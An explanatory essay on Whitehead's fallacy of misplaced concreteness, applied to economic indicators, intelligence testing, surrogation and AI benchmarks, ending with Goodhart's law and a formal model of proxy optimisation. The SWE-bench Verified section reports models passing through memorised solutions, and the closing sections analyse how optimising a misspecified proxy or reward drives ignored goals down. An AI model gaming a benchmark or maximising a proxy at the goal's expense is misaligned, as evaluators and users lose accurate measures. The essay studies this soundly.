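# Whitehead's fallacy of misplaced concreteness and the treatment of metrics and rewards as goals

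## What did Whitehead mean by the fallacy of misplaced concreteness?

The fallacy of misplaced concreteness is the error of mistaking an abstraction for concrete reality. The English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947) named it in *Science and the Modern World* (1925), a book of lectures on how physics since the seventeenth century had shaped how people thought about other subjects. Critics of economics later adopted the phrase, and it now seems a natural description of a common mistake about numbers.

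Suppose a school gives its pupils a mathematics test. The score records how many answers a pupil got right on one morning. It leaves out what she could have done with another hour, whether she guessed, and every topic the examiners skipped. The teachers know this. By the end of term, though, they have begun to treat the score as the ability itself. They sort pupils into stronger and weaker groups by score, and when a pupil with a low score solves a hard problem in class, they put it down to luck.

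A metric is a number that people use to represent a quality or a goal, as the score represents mathematical ability. The intended goal is what the people who choose a metric want, in this case pupils who can do mathematics. A proxy is a metric or mathematical function that someone pursues in place of the intended goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and a reward is the number that the algorithm uses to adjust the system's behaviour. The teachers' confusion differs from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. Teachers can mistake the score for the ability even if no pupil crams for the test.

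Whitehead's own examples came from physics, and they are stranger than a test score.

### Simple location

Whitehead's main example is a belief about matter that hardly anyone had thought to state. He advised critics of an epoch's philosophy to look for the assumptions people do not know they are making, rather than focus on the positions they defend. He found one such assumption in modern science's usual answer to the old Greek question of what nature consists of. The answer was matter, which was assumed to have a property Whitehead named simple location. A piece of matter has simple location if one can say that it is here in space and here in time without referring to any other region of space or time.

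On this view, one can fully describe a stone's place in the world by saying where it is at a given moment, without referring to any other place or time. Whitehead then points to a difference between space and time. Dividing the stone's volume in two leaves half the stone in each part, but dividing an hour in two leaves the whole stone present in both. The stone is fully itself throughout any period, however short, so it loses nothing if the period shrinks to an instant. The passage of time is therefore incidental to matter. The world becomes a succession of instantaneous arrangements of matter, and each arrangement determines how it will change, because the arrangement of masses determines forces such as gravity. Physicists needed nothing further, and Whitehead readily acknowledges that the scheme worked.

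They had arrived at it by leaving things out, and for good reasons. The first law of motion concerns an ideally isolated system, and Whitehead observes that the system is isolated only in certain abstract characteristics, not in its full concreteness. Similarly, his audience experienced their lecture hall as one roomy space, but he told them that the same hall as a mere multitude of points was "a construction of the logical imagination", as was an instant with no duration. Nobody experiences such points or instants; thinkers arrive at them by dividing what they do experience and imagining that the division goes on without end.

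The mistake came afterwards, when philosophers took simply located matter, the product of this abstraction, for the most concrete thing in nature. Whitehead held that nothing in immediate experience has simple location. He added that this did not make seventeenth-century science wrong, because bits of matter are still legitimate abstractions.

One result of the mistake was a puzzle about induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. If the present arrangement of matter contains no reference to any other time, then nothing we observe in it gives us a reason to expect anything of the next moment. Even a lifetime of watching planets would give us no grounds for trusting the law of gravitation tomorrow. The same difficulty applies to memory. David Hume made this argument famous in the eighteenth century, and Whitehead wondered only why the world had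 to wait for him, since it follows directly from simple location.

### Substance, quality and the colour of things

The second example is closer to everyday thought. Someone looks at a body and notices that it is hard, blue, round and noisy. She observes nothing apart from such qualities, yet she thinks of the body as an underlying substance that has them, and she separates the qualities it could not lose from those it could. Whitehead did not object to this way of talking, because he thought people could not keep their ideas straight for daily use without it. But he asked how concretely they were thinking when they talked this way, and concluded that they were handling "simplified editions" of the facts in front of them.

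The problem begins with qualities such as colour and sound. Seventeenth-century physicists explained light either as waves in an ether or as a stream of minute particles. On both theories, what passes from the body to the eye is matter in motion, and so is what then happens in the eye, nerves and brain. Blue appears nowhere in either account. Galileo had already remarked that without eyes, ears and noses there would be no colours, sounds or smells. John Locke, following Descartes, developed a theory that bodies really possess qualities such as mass, while colours and scents belong to minds, which project them onto bodies. Whitehead pointed out that, on this theory, we credit the rose with a scent that is really ours, poets should address their odes to the human mind, and nature is "a dull affair, soundless, scentless, colourless".

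Whitehead called this picture unrivalled as a way to organise research, but also "quite unbelievable". He argued that the paradox arises only because people have mistaken their abstractions for concrete realities. Physicists described the transmission of light in terms that did not include colour. Philosophers then treated that description as a complete account of nature, so they had to place colour somewhere else. Some accepted mind and matter as equals, some put mind inside matter and some put matter inside mind, but Whitehead thought they were all rearranging the same abstractions.

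A materialist can reply that the absence of colour from physics is a discovery about nature rather than an omission. Whitehead's argument does not refute this reply by logic alone. It depends on his conviction that immediate experience, with its colours and stretches of time, is concrete, and that physicists arrive at their concept of matter by leaving parts of that experience out.

### Why abstraction is not the error

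Whitehead was criticising a mistake in how people use abstractions, not abstract thought itself. The French philosopher Henri Bergson came closer to attacking abstract thought when he complained that the intellect distorts nature by "spatialising" it. Whitehead shared his complaint about instantaneous matter but did not accept that the intellect must distort what it grasps. He called the error "merely the accidental error of mistaking the abstract for the concrete", where "accidental" means that people can avoid it, though in this case very few did.

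Whitehead thought that a logical thinker who keeps to a limited group of abstractions can deduce a great deal, because she is working with clear-cut things and relations. If the abstractions are well founded, meaning that they do not omit everything important in experience, her deductions will include important truths. But she has still left other things out, and her habits of thought are not suited to dealing with them when they matter. "You cannot think without abstractions", Whitehead wrote, and he concluded that people must keep revising the ones they have. He gave this job to philosophy, which he called "the critic of abstractions".

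Whitehead thought that almost any idea that jogs people out of their current abstractions may be better than none. He drew this lesson from Pierre Louis Maupertuis, an eighteenth-century mathematician who began from the theological notion that a particle's whole path must achieve some perfection worthy of God. Maupertuis therefore looked for a quantity that the actual path keeps as small as possible, and he found what physicists now call the principle of least action.

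In *Process and Reality* (1929), his main work of metaphysics, Whitehead gave a more technical definition. He says the chief error in philosophy is overstatement, and its two main forms are the fallacy of misplaced concreteness and overconfidence in deduction from supposedly certain premises. A thinker commits the fallacy by neglecting "the degree of abstraction involved" in considering an actual entity only so far as it exemplifies certain categories of thought. "Actual entity" is his term for the ultimate constituents of the world. Abstraction comes in degrees in this definition, and Whitehead measures a philosophy's success by its "comparative" avoidance of the fallacy. Some sets of categories can therefore avoid the fallacy better than others, but nobody should expect one that leaves nothing out.

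### The dispute over the concrete

Whitehead's readers have not agreed on what he thought matter was an abstraction from, and their disagreement began with the phrase "simple location". *Whitehead's Denial of Simple Location* (Alston, 1951) collects the rival interpretations. Some commentators thought Whitehead was rejecting absolute space and time, the view that places exist independently of whatever occupies them. Others took him to deny that each thing is confined to one region, or to assert that a thing's relations in space and time are part of what it is. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy claimed to find seven different senses of the phrase.

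Alston shows that the first of these readings, though natural, fails because Whitehead says outright that simple location makes sense whether space is absolute or relative. Alston proposed instead that "simple" means "single", and that the fallacy is therefore to hold that a thing can be in only one region of space-time. As evidence he cites Whitehead's remark that, in a certain sense, everything is everywhere at all times. The remark makes more sense given Whitehead's mature system, in which the world is made up of momentary acts of experience, each of which literally contains earlier ones as parts.

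Nathaniel Lawrence challenged this in 1953, and Alston conceded in *Simple Location* (1954) that his earlier remarks needed changing. Lawrence had read *Science and the Modern World* (1925) in light of Whitehead's earlier works, where each event occupies one region but an object, such as a colour, can be present in nature in many ways, including by location. Alston read it in light of *Process and Reality*. He now granted that the text supports both readings, but kept his own because of where he judged Whitehead's thought to be heading. He also admitted that he found the book "in itself unintelligible".

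Alston notes in passing that both sides agree Whitehead accused scientific materialism of misplaced concreteness, but disagree about the concrete fact from which matter is an abstraction. This disagreement matters beyond scholarship because a critic who says that others have mistaken the abstract for the concrete must also explain what the concrete is. For matter, Whitehead's explanation was a whole metaphysics, which few people who use the phrase "misplaced concreteness" today want to defend.

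### Reification and vicious abstractionism

Many writers use "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" as a synonym for reification, which means treating an abstract concept as if it were a thing that exists in its own right. People reify when they speak of "the market" as an agent with moods, or when they infer from an intelligence score that there is a single thing in the head for it to measure, an example the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made well known. The two ideas overlap, but an objection to reification is that people have treated something as real when it isn't, while Whitehead mostly objects that people forget how much an abstraction leaves out. He grants that there are entities corresponding to the physicist's concept of matter. Griffin, in *Matter, Consciousness, and the Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness*, likewise describes the error as assuming that an abstraction from a concrete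 reality is the whole of it.

The American psychologist and philosopher William James described nearly the same fault sixteen years before Whitehead's book. In *The Meaning of Truth*, James (1909) called it "vicious abstractionism". A thinker picks out one salient feature of a concrete situation and classes the situation under it. This is useful because the class name reminds her of consequences to look for. The vice begins when she treats the situation as "nothing but" a case of the concept, as if it had no other features. James valued concepts as much as Whitehead did, and wrote that without them people would be like men hopping on one foot.

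James's example was free will. A man gives a dollar to a blind beggar and believes he could have done otherwise. The philosopher George Fullerton had argued that if the act was free, it must have come from nowhere, and so had nothing to do with the man's tender heart or the beggar's misery. James replied that Fullerton had singled out one small element, the break at the moment of choice, and used it to deny all the continuity around it. He compared the choice to a railway switch, since a train has the same passengers and momentum whichever way the switch sends it.

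James criticized bad reasoning, and one can accept his diagnosis without any view about what nature consists of. Whitehead criticized a theory of nature that scientists had found successful for three centuries, and he meant to replace it. Murata (2023), in *“Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness” and the Reality*, accordingly separates the concept's use as a warning to scientists from its part in Whitehead's later philosophy. Treating the three terms as synonyms preserves the warning but leaves out the theory of nature. That may matter little for a test score, since one doesn't need a metaphysics of events to see that a score is less than an ability. But a person who applies Whitehead's phrase to a score cannot use his argument about matter as support.

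### From political economy to national product

Whitehead himself applied the idea to modern society in the last chapter of *Science and the Modern World*. He argued that professional training produces "minds in a groove", because each profession advances by attending to one set of abstractions and its members think about the rest of life superficially. His main example was political economy, the older name for economics. He thought it "very arguable" that the subject did more harm than good in its first period after Adam Smith's death in 1790. He credited economists with destroying many fallacies and teaching people how to think about the industrial changes then in progress. But he thought they had also "riveted on men a certain set of abstractions", so industry lost its human side. A factory is machinery and a source of wealth to its stockholders, but it is also a community of operatives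 and a service to the public. People who thought only in terms of goods and capital came to see the operatives merely as hands from the pool of labour.

The chapter does not name the fallacy, but it describes the pattern Whitehead had found in physics, in which a method succeeds within limits that its users then neglect. It is thin as history. Whitehead's evidence includes a railway bridge that spoiled the Thames at Charing Cross and an 1830 essay in which Macaulay mocked the poet Southey for judging industry by whether a factory is as pretty as a cottage. He also spreads the blame over Protestant taste, scientific materialism and ordinary greed. But he notices that people carry on commerce in the abstractions of political economy, so these abstractions affect the people they describe, whereas a philosopher's mistake about matter does not change matter. An employer who thinks of workers as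 hands, for example, will treat them accordingly.

According to the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Whitehead on Economics* (2008), he wrote little else directly about economics and did not object to economic theory being abstract, since all theory is. The economist Herman Daly and the theologian John Cobb applied his idea to economics most fully, in their 1989 book *For the Common Good*. In the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Further Commentary on the Work of Economist Herman Daly*, Cobb recalls that they organised much of the book around four abstractions: the market, economic success, land, and *Homo economicus*, the self-contained individual who wants the most goods for the least labour. He says economists admit that this individual is an abstraction and then forget it. Daly and Cobb traced the habit to the profession's wish to resemble physics. In a passage that Beliefnet reproduces, they say that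 this meant choosing to mathematise, and that mathematics can work only with what people can formalise.

Their treatment of economic success applies Whitehead's fallacy to a metric. *Alternatives to Gross National Product* (England, 1997) traces estimates of national income back to Sir William Petty in the seventeenth century. The modern versions are gross national product (GNP) and the closely related gross domestic product (GDP), which add up what an economy produces. *Political Perception and Ensemble of Macro Objectives and Measures* (Ziegler, 2007) quotes Daly and Cobb's objection that GNP per head ignores "the human relationships that make up so much of what is prized". Daly also objected, in Victor's summary, that GDP does not distinguish the benefits of economic activity from its costs. These objections apply even if the statisticians have added correctly, because politicians and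 voters can misread an accurate measure of activity as a measure of welfare.

Ziegler gives a good example of the misreading from the European Union's Lisbon strategy of 2000, which names sustainable economic growth as a goal and uses GDP as one of the indicators of progress. Ziegler found growth stated as an objective in eleven paragraphs, mostly without a reason. One of those paragraphs presents growth as a means to greater prosperity, which suggests that growth was not the intended goal.

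In an appendix to their book, Daly and Cobb offer an alternative to GNP, the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare. By that index, Meadows (1990) reported, the welfare of the average American peaked in 1976 and then slowly declined, while GNP per head rose in every year of the 1980s except 1982. It would be a mistake to conclude that American welfare itself peaked in 1976 because, as Ziegler points out, the index rests on personal consumption, although Daly and Cobb insist that people are "persons-in-community" whose well-being depends on their relations with one another. Ziegler defends the index as a way to discredit GDP but doubts that it measures sustainable welfare. All the articles he knew of on Daly and Cobb's work dealt with the index, and the roughly five hundred pages explaining what such a number leaves out had received little or no attention.

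## Is mistaking a score for what it measures the same error?

People confuse scores with what they measure in two ways. They may infer a quality such as general intelligence from test scores and then treat it as a thing inside the test-takers. Or they may lose sight of the quality and treat the score as what mattered all along. Whitehead defined the fallacy as mistaking an abstraction for concrete reality. This definition fits the first error quite well, but the second only in some cases.

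### General intelligence as a thing

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a quantity, *g*, for what the tests have in common. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) explains that researchers observe only performance on specific tasks, such as repeating a string of digits, and estimate *g* statistically as a hidden factor that varies with performance on all the tasks.

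In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reifying *g*. He accepted that scores on different tests rise and fall together, but objected that either good schooling or inherited ability could produce this pattern. He added that *g* is only one of several mathematically equivalent ways to summarise the same scores. L. L. Thurstone, for example, described them using several separate abilities and no dominant general one. Gould concluded that the arithmetic could not show that *g* was a single thing in the brain.

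Psychologists can reply that *g* does not have to be a thing in the brain to be useful. It is a construct, a quality that researchers infer from measures because they cannot observe it directly. Other sciences depend on constructs too, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives gravity and the centre of mass as examples. Burden argues that a construct is justified if researchers agree on what it means and have evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Successful prediction is one kind of evidence. The psychologist Arthur Jensen defended IQ tests this way, saying that they help predict how well people perform in "a larger, more important sphere of activity".

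This is a good defence of *g* as a tool, but it doesn't answer Gould's objection, because a test could predict job performance whether *g* is one property of brains or the combined effect of many. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that somebody must decide which activities are important enough to predict, and that this decision is partly ethical.

Gould's argument does not depend on Whitehead, but the error he described fits Whitehead's definition. A psychologist starts with many particular performances, abstracts what they share, and then treats that abstraction as a concrete thing that produced them. Burden does cite Whitehead, using "misplaced concreteness" as another name for reification and applying it to the capabilities of AI systems. In his view, evaluators have to reify capabilities such as "navigational skills" to measure them, and they go wrong only when they skip validation.

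### When the measure replaces the construct

Accounting researchers have studied the other mistake. Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and surveys them. After a while its managers work to raise the survey result and rarely think about the customers. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call this surrogation, meaning that managers act as though the measure were the construct it stands for. The researchers based their predictions on attribute substitution, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead.

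In two experiments by Choi and colleagues, managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic construct showed more surrogation than managers whose pay depended on several, as one would expect if having several measures reminds people that none of them is the goal. But pay is an awkward way to study confusion, because a manager whose bonus depends on a survey has a reason to pursue a high score even if she knows exactly what the survey leaves out.

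In their next study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who took part in selecting a strategy were less prone to surrogation. To their surprise, they did not find the same benefit when managers deliberated about the strategy without choosing it. They concluded that making the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" seems too strong, since failing to detect an effect of deliberation does not show that it has none.

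In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, while people read phrases naming either measures or strategic objectives. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the measures than to the objectives, while regions that respond more to abstract words showed the reverse. Greater brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation, which Black and colleagues take as support for the idea that thinking harder protects against it. The association alone can't establish this, because people who already kept the objective in mind may have had more to think about.

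### Which side is the abstraction?

The brain scans suggest a difficulty in applying Whitehead's phrase to surrogation. A survey result reduces a year of phone calls, late parcels and apologies to one figure, which leaves out almost all the detail. Yet the figure seems more concrete than "customer satisfaction", which is only an idea. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes AI benchmarks as turning abstract concepts into "concrete tasks and metrics". On that description, a manager who puts the survey in place of satisfaction has mistaken something concrete for something abstract, whereas Whitehead's fallacy is to mistake the abstract for the concrete.

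Part of the difficulty comes from the word "concrete". Psychologists call a word concrete if it names something people can perceive or picture. Whitehead meant something closer to "complete", with nothing left out. A survey result can be concrete in the psychologists' sense and very abstract in Whitehead's. The same was true of matter as physicists conceived it, which seemed solid. So the fact that a score feels solid doesn't rule out calling the error misplaced concreteness, and that feeling may help explain why people make it.

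A harder problem is that the goal can also be abstract in Whitehead's sense. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) takes mathematical ability as an example. A software engineer may want to know whether a model is accurate enough for a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thought. They use the same term for different ideas, and each idea leaves something out. Anyone who replaces such an idea with a score has exchanged one abstraction for another. A critic who accused them of Whitehead's fallacy on the grounds that the original idea was concrete would be committing the fallacy.

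Whitehead's phrase works better when the comparison is between a score and the people or events it came from. The schoolteachers who put a weak pupil's good solution down to luck ignored what she had just done because it didn't fit her score. A manager makes the same error if she dismisses a pile of angry letters because the survey result went up. But if she only replaces "satisfy customers" with "raise the survey result" in a plan, "surrogation" describes the change well enough. If she tries to raise the result for her bonus, knowing the survey's faults, she has not confused anything.

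In Whitehead's later definition, abstraction comes in degrees, so one could say that a score is just more abstract than the construct it measures. This is plausible when people know what the construct includes, but if nobody has defined it, they can't tell how much of it the score leaves out.

### What AI benchmarks measure

Undefined constructs are common in AI research. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises this by comparing AI benchmarks to a museum in a children's book about the Muppet Grover. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but one room is just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The benchmarks include ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. Researchers had come to treat results on these as progress towards general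 abilities to see and to understand language.

Raji and colleagues did not deny that benchmarks are useful. In the 1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA promoted shared tests for narrow jobs such as speech recognition, where people could check whether the test resembled the job. No such check is possible for "language understanding". Raji and colleagues also found that developers had assembled benchmark tasks largely from what was easy to obtain and had not designed them as abstractions of any general ability. Whitehead, whom they do not invoke in this argument, thought that an abstraction is well founded if it keeps what is important in experience. If Raji and colleagues are right, many benchmarks fail that condition regardless of how anyone reads the scores.

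Several philosophers and AI researchers have compared AI tests to intelligence tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note that both set standard tasks, score performance on them, and sometimes weight the results into an overall ranking. AI researchers can therefore repeat the error Gould criticized by naming a capability after a pattern of scores and then explaining the scores by the capability. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more careful, since it presents the existence of stable hidden attributes in AI systems as a hypothesis. The comparison is also limited because a test that is valid for people may not be valid for a different kind of test taker. Burden gives the example of a dog, which would score no points on a good human intelligence test, partly because it can't read.

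To measure how widespread these problems are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new benchmarks of language models. They used an AI model for part of the screening, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that remained. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its developers claimed. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems, and a model gets credit only if its final answer matches exactly.

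| What Bean and colleagues recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were contested | 47.8% of those given |
| Papers with evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks that used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

About a fifth of the papers never defined what they were measuring, and nearly half gave no evidence that their benchmark measured it. Branford and Kraft conclude from these figures that many benchmarks are largely useless. Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a benchmark can be valid even if its developers never showed that it was. The reviewers' judgements were also imperfect, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

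Still, the missing evidence makes it easy to read too much into a score, and both enthusiasts and sceptics do. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes optimists who equate higher scores with greater intelligence, and sceptics who treat a low score as proof that language models can never acquire the ability tested.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how a score can be wrong in both directions. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code to fix it. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model never sees. Three experts checked every problem, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable test of whether models can solve "real-world software issues". Developers soon reported scores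 on it whenever they released a new model.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct programs. In one case the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. Others checked for features nobody had asked for.

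OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for a model, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty. The research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that failed all 82 problems could score at most about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

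Other errors raised the scores. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions, so their training data had evidently included them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description omitted. OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same.

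Someone who equated the score with programming ability would have counted a correct program as a lack of skill and a remembered answer as skill. OpenAI avoided this mistake by examining the scored programs, which was possible because programming ability, though hard to define, produces programs that engineers can read.

### Can rankings survive?

A defender of benchmarks can accept all this and still say that a flawed test may put models in the right order. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the best evidence for this reply. They write the general form of an inference from a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means measurements M of models F justify a conclusion I only when combined with further assumptions A. Bolder conclusions need more assumptions. The claim that a model will do as well on new photographs like those in ImageNet mainly requires a large,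 representative sample that the model has not been fitted to. The claim that it is good at classifying images in general also requires evidence from other benchmarks and an argument that the task captures what people mean by classifying images.

When researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study, 16 models kept almost the same order on other image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise against reading an ImageNet score as a general error rate, but accept the rankings as evidence of progress.

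This reply is strong for ImageNet but weaker for SWE-bench Verified, because a model that has seen more of the answers may outrank one that is better at programming. A buyer also can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough for her purpose. But the reply does show that a measure can be useful without accurately representing its construct, provided that people limit what they infer from it.

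### Solving problems and understanding mathematics

Mathematicians have had a similar argument about famous unsolved problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

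The medallists say the proxy used to work because a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI system can now supply the solution before any of that has happened, and the medallists fear that a large number of such results will crowd out this process. They do not mention Whitehead, and his phrase would fit poorly if they were complaining only that companies have substituted one goal for another, since "understanding" is as abstract as any construct. It fits better where they describe the teaching and discussion that a bare "true" or "false" leaves out.

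In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that answers without understanding are not enough even for practical purposes, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and sees no reason to treat machine-generated proofs differently.

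In the other response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they have criticized their own profession too little. Departments were counting papers and citations, and judging young mathematicians by their publication lists, long before AI could prove theorems. Doğan wishes the medallists had used their declaration to call for changes in what the profession rewards.

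## When does pursuing a proxy damage the goal?

A hiring committee that counts a candidate's papers may learn something about her research. But once young researchers know that their careers depend on the count, they may write more papers and do worse research. People usually explain this with Goodhart's law, although the law began as a remark about monetary policy and does not imply that anything gets worse.

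In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary measures that had a stable relationship with it. The relationship usually broke down once the measure became a target, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

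Strathern's version covers any measure and drops Goodhart's cautious "tend to". Both versions describe a failure of the measure rather than damage to the goal. If a central bank's indicator stops tracking inflation, the bank can no longer use it to judge inflation, but inflation may be no higher than before. Explaining damage to the goal requires knowing how the measure failed.

### Four mechanisms

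*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Optimisation here covers both choosing the highest-scoring options and changing the world to raise the score.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a pupil's test score is M = G + X, where G is her ability and X is luck, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Half the variance in scores then comes from ability, so the best prediction of a pupil's ability is half her score. A pupil who scores 4 has a predicted ability of 2. If luck had three times the variance of ability, her predicted ability would be only 1.

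Any imperfect test produces some shortfall of this kind. But a pupil who scores 4 still has a higher expected ability than one who scores 3, so a school that wants able pupils should keep admitting the highest scorers. Those pupils will on average be less able than their scores suggested, but using the test has not made the intake worse. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law. As far as damage is concerned, the objection seems right for this example.

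Extremal failure occurs when the proxy relates to the goal differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. An engineer who learned in ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading would then underestimate the damage from a storm that strong.

In causal failure, the person using the proxy changes its relationship to the goal by acting on it. For example, a planner may use an accurate map of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. If she builds many in one area, they slow the wind there and the map is no longer accurate.

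Adversarial failure involves other people who have their own aims. The usual example is a story about colonial India, which may not be true. British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the reward. The cobra population ended up larger than before.

David Manheim argued in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that regressional and extremal failures are manageable, because developers can limit optimisation and check the metric again before moving into unfamiliar territory. He thought causal failures were harder to avoid. Someone who kills birds to protect crops may not know that the birds also eat pests. Estimating the side effects beforehand will not help her much, because she will use the same mistaken picture of causes that led to the plan.

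### Why ignored features fall

These mechanisms explain how a proxy can diverge from a goal, but not how much pursuing the proxy will damage the goal. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of this damage in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and the philosopher Sven Neth examines it in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026).

The model describes the state of the world by *n* numbers, or features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. The true utility function *u* measures how good a state is and depends on all *n* features. The proxy *û* depends on only *k* < *n* of them. Every state has a cost, and resources are limited, so only some states are feasible. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. Utility, proxy and cost all increase with every feature they depend on.

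Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an optimiser settles on a feasible state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy ignores has its lowest possible value there. If an ignored feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have maximised it.

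Neth gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is just *x*. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The proxy reaches its maximum when *y* is 0 and 2^*x* is 19, which makes *x* about 4.25. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and the optimiser uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty:

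| State (*x*, *y*) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the start | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3), no spare resources left | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0), maximum of the proxy | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first, true utility rises with the proxy. After that, each further gain in happiness is worth less than the beauty lost to achieve it. The last quarter-point gain in happiness reduces beauty by two points.

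### When the fall does harm

The theorem leaves open whether maximising a proxy is harmful, because the ignored features might matter very little, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called Compactness. It holds if, for every level of true utility, the states that reach at least that level within the budget form a closed and bounded set, disregarding the features' lowest possible values. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or take true utility below that level. Given Compactness, optimising a proxy can push true utility below any level, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough.

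Neth objects that this proviso may not hold. In his example beauty cannot fall below zero. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, then maximising happiness still leads to about 4.25, which is a small improvement. Compactness holds in this case, yet the world ends up better than it began. (It could have done better still. An optimiser that spends spare resources first passes through (4, 2), where true utility is 6, and then carries on.)

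He also objects that Compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)) ranks all the states in the same order as *x* + *y* but never falls below zero. If it replaces *x* + *y*, Compactness fails, even though maximising happiness leads to the same poor result.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature the proxy ignores is above its minimum. In the example, the best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Since beauty is above zero there, maximising happiness alone cannot produce the best result.

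Actual Balance holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. It holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Whenever it holds, an optimiser that settles on the proxy's maximum makes the world worse than it is now. Neth illustrates this with a department that maximises its publication count. If its papers now have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance, the department's research will eventually get worse.

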